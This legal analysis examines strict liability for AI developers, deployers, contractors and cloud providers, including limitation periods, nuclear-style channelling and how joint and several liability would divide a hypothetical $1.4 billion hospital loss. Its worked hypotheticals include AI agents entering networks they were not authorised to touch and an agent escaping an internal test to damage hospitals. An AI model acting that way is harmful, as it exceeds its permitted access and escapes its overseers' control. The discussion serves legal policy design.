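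The collection company therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent caused the harm, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. Those arguments will sometimes rest on the same facts, and judges will have to separate them. The company can also blame the developer for training a reckless model, and the developer can blame the company for giving the model too much freedom. A strict liability statute needs a rule like California's, because a deployer could otherwise claim that the agent's own decision broke the causal chain. The statute should also rule out the defence that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, as the ARCH Act does for developers.

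### A narrower activity for deployers

Strict liability for "running an AI agent" would cover a florist who uses an agent to order flowers. A drafter could instead cover "running an agent with dangerous capabilities and little human supervision". This wording would apply to far fewer businesses and describe the risk better.

The phrase "little human supervision" would require a jury to decide how much supervision was enough, which is close to asking whether the deployer was careless. A fixed test, such as whether an employee approves each action that affects someone else's computer, could let a company escape strict liability by paying someone to approve actions without reviewing them. An employee who approves 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. It would be simpler to leave supervision out of the statute, since a deployer that supervises its agents well should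 already have fewer accidents to pay for.

The term "dangerous capabilities" raises a different problem. The agent that answers a shop's e-mail may run on the same weights as one that can attack a power grid, with the developer's safeguards blocking the dangerous uses. For developers, it makes sense to judge the model without safeguards, because the developer controls them. The shop doesn't control them and may not know what the model could do without them, so for deployers the statute should apply the test to the version the business uses.

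Even then, a business could discover only after an accident that its agent was able to break into a hospital. It needs notice beforehand if strict liability is going to influence what it does. The clause might cover:

> Strict liability would cover running an AI agent on or through a computer network after its developer or an independent evaluator has announced that the version in use can break into protected systems without human direction.

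A security company that obtains a model with strong hacking abilities for its work would be strictly liable if the agent strayed into a stranger's network. The florist and probably the collection company would not be. The patient's family would have to prove that the collection company was negligent or sue the developer under a rule on public deployment. That is a real loss of protection if the developer isn't strictly liable, so a legislature that covers deployers this narrowly should cover developers as well. It should also specify that someone who strips out the filters can't rely on an announcement about the filtered version.

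### Hiring somebody else to run the agents

A business could avoid carrying on the activity itself by paying a contractor to do it. For example, a retailer might hire a security firm to look for weaknesses in its network by attacking it with agents. If the agents spread beyond that network and disable a clinic's equipment, the retailer will say that it never ran them.

This argument generally works. In the Wisconsin case *Kelli Brandenburg v. Robert Luethi*, a landowner hired a contractor to spray herbicide, which the neighbours blamed for damage to 79 trees. The court began from the "well-settled" rule that people who hire an independent contractor are not liable for what the contractor does. It then had to consider an exception for inherently dangerous work, under which the hirer may be liable for the contractor's torts. That exception usually requires the contractor to have been careless.

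Section 427A of the Restatement (Second), which can make a developer liable for an outside evaluator's work, goes further because it applies even if nobody was careless, as long as the hirer had reason to know that the work was abnormally dangerous. The retailer would probably be liable if a court or statute had classified this use of agents as abnormally dangerous. A company that hires an accountant who happens to use an agent would have no reason to expect such a risk.

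*Leo Parsons v. Amerada Hess Corporation* describes a related rule that a hirer cannot delegate its duty in ultrahazardous work, even if it carefully chose a competent contractor and kept no control over the job. An article on these rules, *Inherently Dangerous and Ultrahazardous Activities*, gives two reasons from a court that applied the exception for inherently dangerous work, and both apply well to the retailer: a business that benefits from creating unusual dangers should bear some of the responsibility, and a second company with something to lose will attend to safety.

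The contractor's own staff may get less protection. A passage in *Peneschi v. National Steel Corp*, apparently from a dissent, criticises the majority for exempting those who hire a contractor from strict liability to the contractor's employees. An employee of the security firm who was hurt by its AI agents might likewise be unable to hold the firm's client strictly liable.

Section 427A makes customers liable for their contractors, and a cloud provider is normally the contractor. A developer that rents the provider's computers is its customer, so the section gives victims no claim against the provider for what the developer does. That would change if the provider paid the developer to build a model for the provider's own products, because the provider would then be the customer and would know what it had ordered.

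### When supplying an activity becomes carrying it on

Van der Merwe and colleagues mention cloud providers and chip manufacturers as businesses that tort law might usefully govern, but leave the subject to future work. The existing cases mostly favour suppliers. Illinois Courts cites *City of Bloomington v. Westinghouse Electric Corp.* (1989), in which a federal appeals court held that manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous.

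A chip maker has an even better defence, because a chip isn't dangerous in itself and the same type of chip can run a weather forecast. A company that licenses out novels for training is in a similar position. Someone who supplies data chosen to teach a model how to alter viruses has a weaker moral case, but still doesn't train or run a model. If that supplier was careless about who its customer was, negligence law can deal with it.

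Cloud companies are harder to classify, because training and operation take place on their machines and some do much more than rent those machines out. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and according to the report, each also develops its own models.

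| Arrangement | What the supplier decides | Does it carry on the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out standard servers | Who may be a customer | Probably not |
| Building a cluster for one developer | The design of the machines | Probably not |
| Holding shares without votes | Nothing about the model | No |
| Lending engineers to the developer | Possibly some technical choices in training | Depends on what they do |
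| A right to approve training or release | Whether the activity goes ahead | Probably yes |
| Selling access to the developer's model on its own platform | Who uses the model and on what terms | Probably yes, if the activity is public deployment |

Most of these arrangements exist in some form. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and in 2020 described the machine as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. This shows how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft, but not that Microsoft decided how the machine was used. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press coverage that the FTC staff cite. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024.

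Other terms come closer to shared control. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer. At least one partnership allowed employees to spend most of their time inside the partner company, and another document described an interest in sending engineers to help with training and fine-tuning. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model until it was available on the partner's cloud. The report withholds many names and details, so readers can't tell which company had which right. It describes the partnerships as of September 2024, with some later public information, and its staff warn that it is not a formal legal analysis.

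A right to be consulted shouldn't make a cloud company strictly liable if the developer can ignore its advice. A right to delay a release for commercial reasons is also fairly weak grounds for liability, since the company may care only about reaching customers at the same time as its rivals. The case for liability is stronger if the company can insist that the developer release a model despite safety objections.

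The last row of the table, the easiest to overlook, covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google when they sell access to other companies' models through their own platforms. If a criminal uses a model through one of these platforms, the cloud company has accepted the customer, set the terms and supplied the computers that produced the answers. It looks much more like a developer that offers an API than a company that only rents out computers. A drafter who wants to exempt "cloud providers" should say whether the exemption includes this business.

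The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act exempts suppliers of computing power that do not "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, evaluation or release. "Direct" is a useful test, but "materially shape" could describe an engineer who doubles the speed of a training run by changing the cabling. A clearer clause would cover anyone who shares the power to decide whether or how to train, run or release the model. Lending money or owning shares would not be enough. American company law normally limits a shareholder's loss to the amount invested, and a statute would need express wording to change that.

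### Common carriers

A cloud company might compare itself to a railway that has to accept dangerous cargo. Section 521 of the Restatement (Second), quoted in Tort Law's *Section 16.27 Public Duty* (2016), exempts an activity from strict liability if it is carried on under "a public duty imposed upon the actor" as a public officer, public employee or common carrier. The usual justification is that it would be unfair to make a carrier strictly liable for work the law requires it to do.

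Courts disagree about this exception. *National Steel Service Center v. Gibbons* describes a line of decisions that recognise it and a shorter, more recent line that does not. In *Chavez v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co.* (1976), a federal court refused to apply it in California, relying on that state's view that strict liability should distribute losses.

The exception wouldn't help most cloud companies even where courts accept it, because they can choose their customers. A legislature could change that by requiring them to serve all AI developers on equal terms, perhaps to keep them from favouring their partners. They would then have a good argument that the legislature shouldn't make them pay for harm caused by customers they weren't allowed to refuse.

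Section 521 may matter more for public bodies that run agents. A city employee whose legal duties include defending the water system might be exempt from strict liability when a defensive agent damages someone else's network, but a private company running the same agent for its own benefit would not be.

### Channelling liability to one company

Nuclear law avoids many of these questions by making one company responsible, which lawyers call channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident there and must carry insurance or other financial security. Victims generally can't sue the company that designed the reactor or supplied a part. This means victims don't have to discover which part failed, and suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. The American Price-Anderson Act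 has a similar effect, although it allows suppliers to be liable, because the operator's financial protection covers them too.

The proposal on "Critical AI Occurrences" borrows this idea and makes developers exclusively liable. But in nuclear law, the operator is the company that runs the plant, and the reactor's designer is protected from liability. Copying nuclear law literally would make the collection company liable and exempt the developer.

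Treating businesses that run agents like nuclear operators would be a poor choice. A country has a few nuclear operators, each with a licence, a known site and compulsory insurance. The same country may have hundreds of thousands of businesses that run agents, and most could never pay for a catastrophe. For hosted models, the developer is closer to a nuclear operator because it runs the model, can shut it down and is one of a few companies that an insurer could examine. The comparison is weaker for published weights, though the developer is still easier to find than everyone who downloaded a copy.

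Channelling also has a drawback that nuclear law accepts. If victims can sue only the developer, a deployer that gave an agent reckless instructions isn't liable to them. The ARCH Act avoids this by channelling only the strict liability it creates, so victims can still sue a careless deployer or cloud company under other law. Unlike the nuclear conventions, the Act doesn't require the company it makes liable to carry insurance.

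### When the developer cannot pay

The argument for exempting cloud companies, investors and chip makers rests partly on how little they may know about what developers are doing. A cloud company may know how many chips a customer rents but not what the customer is training, which the customer has good commercial reasons to keep private. If the cloud company were strictly liable for harm caused by its customers, it might demand access to their private data or refuse to serve small developers. The largest cloud companies also build models, so they might use safety as a pretext for refusing to serve rivals.

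Victims would have their own reason to sue the cloud company, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer can pay. The partnerships may leave the developer even less able to pay. FTC staff found that the partnerships required developers to spend a large portion of their partners' investment on the partners' cloud services, so money that might otherwise have been available for victims goes back to the cloud company.

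Ramakrishnan's example of a developer worth $5 billion, facing a possible catastrophe of $200 billion, shows what a richer defendant could change. Alone, the developer would choose the basic safety measures under strict liability. Suppose a cloud company that could pay the whole loss were jointly liable. The combined cost to the two companies, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Safety measures | Price | Expected damages | Total for both companies |
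|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 200 | 400 |

They would now do best with the comprehensive measures. The cloud company could write those measures into the contract and charge more if the developer refused. But this works only if the cloud company can tell whether the developer has adopted them. If it can't, it will raise every developer's price to cover the risk, so careful developers will pay for some of the risk that careless ones create.

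A legislature could make cloud companies liable only for damages that the developer's assets and insurance cannot cover, and only when they have rented out enough computing power for a very large training run. That would protect them from ordinary claims, but they would still have to insure against a catastrophe over which they might have little influence.

A lighter rule would require the cloud company to check, before renting out that much computing power, that the developer has enough liability insurance. The cloud company would be liable for the missing cover only if it skipped the check. An insurance certificate is much easier to verify than a training run, and the insurer would be responsible for examining the developer's safety measures. The rule would not apply to a developer that owns its data centres, so the legislature would also need to require developers themselves to carry insurance.

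## When the activity ends and time to sue runs out

Some deadlines for suing run from the defendant's act, so the choice of covered activity can determine whether a victim sues in time. If liability covers only training, the deadline could start running when the training run ends, even though the developer may sell access to the model for years afterward.

### Four rules about time

A claim **accrues** when the injured person could first sue and win, which is usually the day of the injury. If rock from a blast smashes a greenhouse on 1 June 2027 in a state with a three-year limitation period, the owner has until 1 June 2030 to sue.

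The **discovery rule** delays the start of the limitations period until the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, of the injury and, in many states, its cause. If an agent corrupts a clinic's records in 2027 and nobody could reasonably have noticed before 2029, the three-year period ends in 2032.

Courts can be strict about what people should have known. In the Supreme Court of Louisiana case *Hogg v. Chevron USA, Inc* (2010), gasoline had leaked from a service station towards a neighbouring property. In 2001 and 2002 a state agency wrote to the property's owners about the leak and about gasoline chemicals in a stream on their land. The owners thought the letters described an unfinished investigation, and they didn't sue until 2007. The court held that the letters had started the one-year limitation period. If an AI developer tells a company that an agent may have entered the company's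 network, the company should probably count its deadline to sue from that day.

A **statute of repose** bars claims brought more than a set time after the defendant's last relevant act, even if nobody was hurt within that time. CTS Corporation sold an electronics plant in North Carolina in 1987. Residents on and near the site learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, and they sued in 2011. State law barred claims brought more than ten years after the defendant's last act, so their time to sue had run out in 1997. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal statute that applies the discovery rule to hazardous waste claims does not override state statutes of repose. The Court added that judges can pause a limitation period for a diligent plaintiff who faces extraordinary obstacles, but not a period of repose.

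Under the **continuing-tort doctrine**, the time limit for suing does not start to run while the defendant continues the wrongful conduct that causes the harm. In an earlier Louisiana case, which the *Hogg* judges followed, gasoline from two companies' tanks damaged the same telephone cables. Texaco's tanks were replaced in 1971 and Shell's in 1975, the year the telephone company sued. Its claim against Shell was in time, but its claim against Texaco was too late.

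### Finished acts and continuing activities

The doctrine usually requires the defendant's conduct, not just the damage, to continue. The Illinois decision *Powell v. City of Danville* contrasts a city that kept dumping sewage into a stream with a company that had stopped dumping toxic waste by 1974, although the waste was still leaching.

English law makes a similar distinction. *Jalla and another v Shell International Trading and Shipping Company and another* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a leak of at least 40,000 barrels of oil off Nigeria in a single day in 2011. The claimants sued one of the companies more than six years after the oil allegedly reached the shore, and argued that the nuisance continued until somebody cleaned it up. The court rejected that argument, as Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies the Bounds of Continuing Nuisance* (2023) reports. FTB Chambers'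 *Jalla v Shell* suggests, as a practical test, asking whether a court could still usefully order the defendant to stop.

A court could order a developer to stop selling API access, but an order to stop publishing weights achieves little once thousands of people have copies.

| Activity | When it ends | What can still cause harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | When the developer finishes the run | The trained model, wherever it is |
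| Storing weights | When the developer deletes its last copy | A copy that a thief took earlier |
| Internal deployment | When the developer stops running the model | Damage that has already begun, such as hidden malicious code |
| API service | When the developer cuts off access | Plans or code that users obtained earlier |
| Open-weight release | On the day of publication | Every downloaded copy |

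The last row is open to dispute if the developer leaves the file on its website. Each visitor who downloads it then gets a new copy from the developer, so a victim could argue that the release continued until the attacker's download, perhaps four years after publication. The argument is reasonable if the attacker used the developer's page but weak if he got the weights from somebody else. A statute can avoid the dispute by defining the date of release as the day the developer first published that version.

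A developer's continuing activity doesn't extend the time to sue over every past harm. If a criminal uses an API to poison a town in 2028, the families' limitation period runs from when they discover the poisoning, even if the developer is still selling access in 2035. The choice between covering training and covering deployment matters more under a statute of repose, which runs from the defendant's last relevant act. For a developer liable for deployment, that act was serving the criminal, probably not long before the attack, whereas a developer liable for training may have finished training ten years earlier.

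### Radium under the factory floor

Without a statute of repose, strict liability can last for generations. *T&E Industries, Inc. v. Safety Light Corporation* (1991), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case, concerned a company that extracted radium from ore at a plant in the city of Orange from about 1917 to 1926. The company recovered about 80 per cent of the radium and dumped the leftover ore on its own land. It sold the site in 1943, and the buyer built an extension over the waste.

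T&E, an electronics manufacturer, bought the property in 1974. A state official found high radiation there in 1979, and T&E sued in 1981. In 1991 the court held the radium company's successor strictly liable for an activity that had ended about 65 years earlier. It reasoned that transferring the land does not necessarily end liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. If strict liability covers training, a developer that sells a finished model could likewise remain liable for having trained it.

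North Carolina's ten-year rule would have led to a different result. If the 1943 sale was the company's last act, the claim would have expired in 1953, 21 years before T&E bought the land.

The successor also argued that in 1926 nobody knew the discarded ore was dangerous. Scientists did not generally accept the link between radon, a gas that radium gives off, and lung cancer until the 1960s. The court did not decide whether strict liability requires knowledge of the danger, because the company had known enough to be liable either way. One employee wore a lead-lined apron, and the president had cut off his own fingertip after radium lodged under the nail. A developer sued over an ability that nobody noticed until years after release would make the same argument, and its case might be stronger. A drafter should therefore specify whether liability requires that the developer could have foreseen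 the danger when it acted.

Strict liability claims over old pollution can expire. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Haddonbrook Associates v. General Electric Co* (2011) describes a landowner who sued almost 13 years after its predecessor tried, in 1991, to join a case about a neighbouring landfill. A federal appeals court held that none of the landowner's claims, including the strict liability claim, concerned a continuing tort, so all of them were too late.

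### Whether a new law reaches an old model

American courts usually presume that a new statute doesn't impose liability for acts completed before it took effect, unless the legislature clearly says so. Suppose a strict liability statute takes effect on 1 July 2028, and in 2029 a terrorist uses weights that a developer published in 2027. If the statute covers training or release, the developer finished the covered activity before the statute took effect, so the presumption applies. If the developer was selling API access and chose to continue after 1 July, applying the statute to that later service isn't retroactive. The same is true of continued storage and internal deployment.

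A legislature can choose among three dates:

- **The date of the harm.** The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill covers harm after its effective date, regardless of when the developer built or released the model.
- **The date of the act.** The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate that would give AI developers some immunity, applies to acts or omissions on or after 1 December 2025.
- **The date of the lawsuit.** The AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, which the National Law Review says could raise concerns about fairness and due process.

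The institute's ARCH Act specifies only when it takes effect. People harmed by a model that predates it would cite section 5(b), which attaches liability to catastrophic harm, while the developer would cite section 5(a), which describes the activity as development, training and release. The drafter could settle the dispute by copying the sentence from the product bill.

Applying strict liability to weights released before the law would compensate victims, but it couldn't make those releases safer, since nobody can recall the weights, and the developer couldn't have bought insurance for a liability that didn't exist. A reasonable compromise would apply strict liability immediately to storage, internal deployment and API service, and keep negligence as the standard for the earlier releases.

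### Withdrawals, updates and later fine-tuning

Withdrawing a model from an API stops new harmful requests, but the developer can still be liable for what users did with earlier answers. Taking down published weights prevents much less later use, because others may already have copies. If liability attaches to training, neither step undoes the training, but a developer that has kept the only copies can prevent later use by deleting them.

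A new model from a new training run starts a new activity with its own dates. Updates to an existing model are less clear. Developers would prefer to count from the original launch, and victims from the latest update. The time to sue should run from an update only if that update contributed to the harm. An update that adds a hacking ability should give victims ten years from that update to sue over hacking, but a later update that only corrects the model's spelling shouldn't extend that time.

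A stranger's fine-tuning is the stranger's own activity, so there is little reason for it to restart the time to sue the original developer. The developer's failure to respond probably wouldn't restart it either. The owners in *Hogg* argued that failing to contain the gasoline was a separate wrong, but the court said that failing to correct an earlier wrong is not a continuing wrong.

### Product deadlines in America and Europe

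Some states have separate statutes of repose for product claims, which commonly run from the product's sale or delivery. These statutes may not protect a developer sued under the activity rule, because the victim isn't claiming that a product was defective. If the developer only trained, stored or internally used the model, there may also be no sale or delivery to count from. A broader statute like North Carolina's, which runs from the defendant's "last act or omission", fits an activity better.

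The new Product Liability Directive, the EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets both kinds of limit. Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a business that can be liable. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market or into service, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear and the claimant couldn't sue within ten years. A claimant who sues before the right expires keeps it against the business sued. A correction published in May 2026 makes the directive apply to products supplied after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

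The ten years run from a model's first supply, even if the developer keeps selling access to it. If a product is substantially modified, a new ten-year period starts when the modified product is supplied. DataGuidance notes that a software update, or an AI system's continuous learning, can be a substantial modification. A developer that regularly makes major updates may therefore face a series of ten-year periods.

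### A release in 2027 and an attack in 2032

Suppose a developer covered by the ARCH Act publishes a model's weights on 15 January 2027. A small firm modifies them in 2030. On 10 March 2032 a criminal uses the modified model in an attack that kills 150 people. Investigators trace the attack to that model on 1 June 2034. The Act was in force before the release, and the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

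| Time limit | Runs from | Ends | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act's five years for open weights | Release | 15 January 2032 | The attack comes 55 days too late |
| ARCH Act's six years to sue, with no statute of repose | Discovery of the injury | 10 March 2038 | Families could sue if the general clause applies |
| The same six years, with a ten-year statute of repose | Release, for the repose period | 15 January 2037 | Families would have almost 14 months less |

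The first row may end the strict liability claim. But section 5(b) of the Future of Life Institute's Act makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" and has no end date. The families would argue that the open-weight clause adds to this general clause without limiting it. The developer would reply that the five-year limit would be pointless if victims could always use the general clause. The developer's argument seems stronger, but the text doesn't settle the matter. A drafter could settle it by beginning section 5(b) with "except as provided in subsection (d)" or by deleting the five-year limit.

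The Act's five-year limit is also unclear, because "occurring within five (5) years" could refer to the harm or to the deployment that caused it. It most naturally refers to the harm. But if it refers to the deployment, and the criminal first ran the modified model in 2031, the families could still sue.

The outcome might change if a large AI company had made the modification and published its own version in 2030. Its five years would run until 2035, so it would be strictly liable for the attack. The families could then argue that the original developer was liable too, because the Act makes every frontier developer in the chain of development jointly liable.

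The six-year deadline runs from discovery of the injury, and the families knew of the deaths in March 2032, so tracing the model in 2034 probably doesn't give them more time. If the investigation had taken until 2039, their claim would have expired before they knew whom to sue. The AI LEAD Act would be better for them on this point because its four-year deadline runs from discovery of both the harm and its cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

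A statute of repose matters more when the attack comes later. If the criminal struck in March 2038, a ten-year statute would have ended the claim more than a year before anybody died. With no statute of repose, the families would have until March 2044 to sue if the general clause applied.

### How long a developer should be exposed

Developers have a fair case for a final cut-off. Witnesses forget, documents disappear, and an insurer can't easily price a risk that never ends. Even under the six-year record-keeping duty in the Future of Life Institute's product bill, the developer could lawfully have discarded its records of the 2027 release by the time investigators traced the attack. If liability lasts longer than six years, the duty to keep records should too.

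Buried radium stays dangerous for centuries, but the extra danger from an old model release may shrink quickly, which helps developers. A criminal in 2037 will probably have better options than a model released in 2027. However, a newer model may have stronger safeguards, and people may discover how to make the old one more capable.

Some harms appear long after the attacker uses the model. Someone could use a published model in its fourth year to plant malicious code in a power grid and trigger the code in the seventh. A rule that covers only harm within five years of release would exclude those injuries, even though the attacker used the model within that time. A better rule would require the attacker to have used the model within a fixed number of years after release, and would allow a longer final period for the injury to emerge. The statute should also pause that final period while a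 developer conceals a theft or an incident, so that the developer can't escape liability by concealing it until the period ends.

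## One chain of events under different definitions

An invented case shows how much depends on the definition. Developer A trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses it internally, sells access through an API and later publishes the weights. Modifier B, a small firm, removes the safeguards with 10²³ FLOP and posts its version online. Deployer C, an IT contractor, rents servers from D, a cloud company, and runs B's version on them as an agent meant to repair weaknesses in the networks of C's clients. Fourteen months after A published the weights, the agent enters and disables the network of a large hospital group that isn't a client. It ruins scanners, pumps and laboratory machines, causing $1.4 billion in property damage but no injuries.

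Suppose also that A never tested how easily someone could remove the safeguards, B gave no warning about its version, and C gave the agent more access than the job needed. D rented out ordinary servers and had no reason to suspect anything. The hospital group then has a plausible negligence claim against A, B and C, but not against D.

### Six definitions, one accident

In each row, the definition is the only strict liability rule in force.

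| Definition | Strictly liable | Liable only if negligent | Probably escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | A | B, C | D |
| Any operation of a frontier model | C | A, B | D, unless "operation" includes hosting |
| Public deployment by the developer, through an app or API | Nobody | A, B, C | D |
| Open-weight release | A, and B if the rule covers altered copies | C, and otherwise B | D |
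| Product distribution, under the Future of Life Institute's product bill | If the model was defective: A, B, C and possibly D | If it wasn't: A, B, C | D, if there was no defect |
| ARCH Act | A | B, C | D |

In the third row, A is not strictly liable even though it sold access to the public, because the agent ran on a downloaded copy and A's API service had nothing to do with the accident. A would be strictly liable if the drafter borrowed the definition of "deploy" from California's SB 53. In AGORA's copy of the law, deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, which covers publishing weights.

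SB 53's way of counting compute could also cause a problem in the first row, because it includes the original training run in a modified model's total. B's version therefore counts as a model of 3.001 × 10²⁶ FLOP. B still isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, because B itself used only 10²³ FLOP. But a liability statute that applied SB 53's model definition to "anyone who trains" such a model could make B strictly liable.

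A has also operated a frontier model, both internally and for its API customers. That doesn't make it strictly liable in the second row, because neither operation caused the damage.

The product row has the most potential defendants, but the hospital group must prove a defect to hold any of them liable. B counts as a developer under the Future of Life Institute's product bill because it controls its altered version. D appears in the table because the bill's definition of a distributor mentions "hosting". D would answer that it rented servers to C but made no model available to anybody, and that the rental was not a proximate cause of the damage. A might argue that it gave the weights away and so distributed no product. The bill weakens that argument because, when several developers contributed to a model, it treats a developer that released the weights as a manufacturer.

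The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act sets a $1 billion threshold for property damage. Suppose $600 million of the $1.4 billion is the cost of replacing corrupted software and records. A would argue that only the other $800 million is property damage. The Act doesn't define property, whereas SB 53 defines it as tangible or intangible. The hospital group could avoid this dispute by relying on the Act's separate ground for disrupting critical infrastructure, but a warehouse company with the same losses might not be able to.

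### If the weights are stolen, or a test goes wrong

In the first variant, a thief copies the weights before A publishes anything, and A then decides not to publish. B obtains the stolen copy, and the rest happens as before. In the second, A's own agent escapes from an internal test and damages the hospitals, so B, C and D are not involved.

| Definition | Strictly liable after a theft | Strictly liable after an internal test |
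|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | A | A, if the run has passed the threshold |
| Any operation of a frontier model | C | A |
| Public deployment by the developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Open-weight release | Not A; possibly B | Nobody |
| Product distribution | If the model was defective: B and C; A disputed | Disputed, even if the model was defective |
| ARCH Act | Probably A | Probably A |

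Where A isn't strictly liable, it can still be liable in negligence if its security or its test was careless. Adopting California's definition of "deploy" would not cover the internal test. That definition excludes giving a model to someone else mainly to develop or evaluate it, so even a test by an outside evaluator would not count as deployment.

### What A pays when B cannot

Suppose a jury finds A, B and C all liable for the original accident and assigns them 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the responsibility. Their shares are $700 million, $560 million and $140 million. B is insolvent and pays nothing. C can pay, and the hospital group did nothing wrong.

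Under **joint and several liability**, the hospital group can collect the whole $1.4 billion from any one liable defendant. Under **several liability**, each defendant owes only its own share, so the hospital group loses B's $560 million. A defendant that has paid more than its share can seek **contribution** from the others. The usual defence of joint and several liability is that leaving an innocent plaintiff unpaid is more unfair than burdening a slightly responsible defendant who has money (law firm Kennedys, *The consequences of being even 1% liable when two or more defendants*).

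States differ widely on joint and several liability. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey last updated in June 2026, counts seven states with pure joint and several liability, 29 with modified versions and 14 with several liability only. Rhode Island, where legislators introduced two of the AI bills, is among the seven. Kennedys counts 15 pure jurisdictions, so a drafter should check the state's own statute rather than rely on a survey. The American Law Institute's Restatement volume on apportionment (2000) also sets out several alternative "tracks" for harm with more than one cause.

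This is what each rule would cost A, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | A may have to pay at first | A recovers from C | A's final cost | Hospital group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, no contribution | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with C contributing its own share | 1,400 | 140 | 1,260 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with B's share divided between A and C | 1,400 | 233 | 1,167 | 0 |
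| Joint and several only at 50 per cent or more | 1,400 | 140 | 1,260 | 0 |
| Joint and several only above 50 per cent | 700 | 0 | 700 | 560 |
| Several only | 700 | 0 | 700 | 560 |

In the third row, A and C split B's $560 million in proportion to their own shares, 50 to 10. A's part is 560 × 50/60, or about $467 million, in addition to its own $700 million.

Alabama is an example of the first rule, since it generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer. Arkansas follows the last rule. Its statute, which the law firm White and Williams quotes in *Joint and Several Liability*, makes each defendant's liability "several only".

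The Iowa Legislature's *Joint and several liability* makes a defendant jointly and severally liable for economic losses if it bears "fifty percent or more" of the fault. The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires more than 50 per cent, so the same verdict costs A $560 million less in Texas.

Texas juries give their percentages in whole numbers. If the jury gave A 51 per cent and C only 9, A would become jointly and severally liable and would have to cover B's share as well as its own. It would owe $1.274 billion, which is $574 million more than at 50 per cent. A would owe even more if C settled early, because Texas reduces the damages only by the amount of the settlement and allows no contribution from someone who has settled. If C had settled for $50 million, A would owe $1.35 billion, including the $76 million of C's share that the settlement didn't cover.

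California treats economic and non-economic damages differently. The California Supreme Court has explained that before 1986, any liable defendant could owe all the damages, whatever its degree of fault. Voters then approved Proposition 51, and each defendant now owes only its own percentage of non-economic damages, such as compensation for grief, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2*. Economic damages are still joint and several, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that they include repair, replacement and loss of use of property. A could therefore have to pay the whole $1.4 billion. If a patient had also died and a jury had awarded the family $20 million for the loss of companionship, A would owe $10 million of that award.

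The theft variant could be worse for the hospital group under Texas law. If A alleges in time and with enough supporting facts that an unknown criminal helped cause the loss, the jury can assign a percentage of the responsibility to a "John Doe". Suppose it gives the thief 35 per cent, A 30, B 25 and C 10. A pays $420 million and C pays $140 million. The hospital group loses the other $840 million because nobody can find the thief, whose share is $490 million, and B, whose share is $350 million, is insolvent.

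### Why the definition still matters

Joint and several liability applies only among parties that are liable. Suppose the covered activity is "any operation of a frontier model", and the jury finds that A was careful. A then owes nothing under any apportionment rule. C owes the full $1.4 billion as the operator, but if C has only $30 million, the hospital group recovers $30 million.

The ARCH Act imposes joint and several liability only among frontier developers, and A is the only one in this case. In a state with several liability, A could argue that the state's ordinary apportionment law still applies and limits its payment to $700 million. The hospital group would reply that the Act makes A liable for "all catastrophic harm". That reply seems right, but the Act doesn't expressly override apportionment law, and one more sentence in the Act would prevent the argument. The Act's right of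 contribution reaches only other developers, so A would have to rely on the state's general law to recover anything from C.

It is also hard to assign a percentage of responsibility to a defendant that did nothing wrong. Texas juries assign responsibility for negligence, defective products and other conduct that "violates an applicable legal standard". A careful developer could argue that it violated no standard and should be assigned zero per cent. The ARCH Act divides liability among developers by "proportionate causal contribution", which does not depend on fault, and a drafter could use the same test for everyone.

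Under the proposed federal AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be liable for misuse or unauthorised modification, but it can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The hospital group's claim against C would then matter mainly if A went bankrupt.

### Contribution and indemnity clauses

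A can often seek contribution years after the accident because, as Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer explain, the time limit usually runs from the payment to the victim, not from the original wrong. If A pays in 2034 for a 2029 accident, it may still be able to sue C even though the hospital group's own time to sue C has expired.

Indemnity shifts the entire loss, whereas contribution only divides it. CLM, an association for insurance claims professionals, notes that indemnity often comes from a contract. A's licence for the weights could require commercial users to cover any liability the model causes. If C had accepted that clause and had enough money, A could recover everything it paid. Texas expressly lets contractual indemnities prevail over its apportionment rules, so the clause could matter more than the jury's percentages. A similar promise from B would be worthless because B is insolvent.

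Both Future of Life Institute bills would void C's promise to A. Their effects would differ if a large AI company, instead of B, made the modification. The ARCH Act would void only promises by people who are not frontier developers, so the large company's promise to cover A would stand. The product bill would void such a promise from anyone in the value chain. Neither bill would stop D from requiring C to cover D's losses, because D isn't a frontier developer.

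### A checklist for a draft definition

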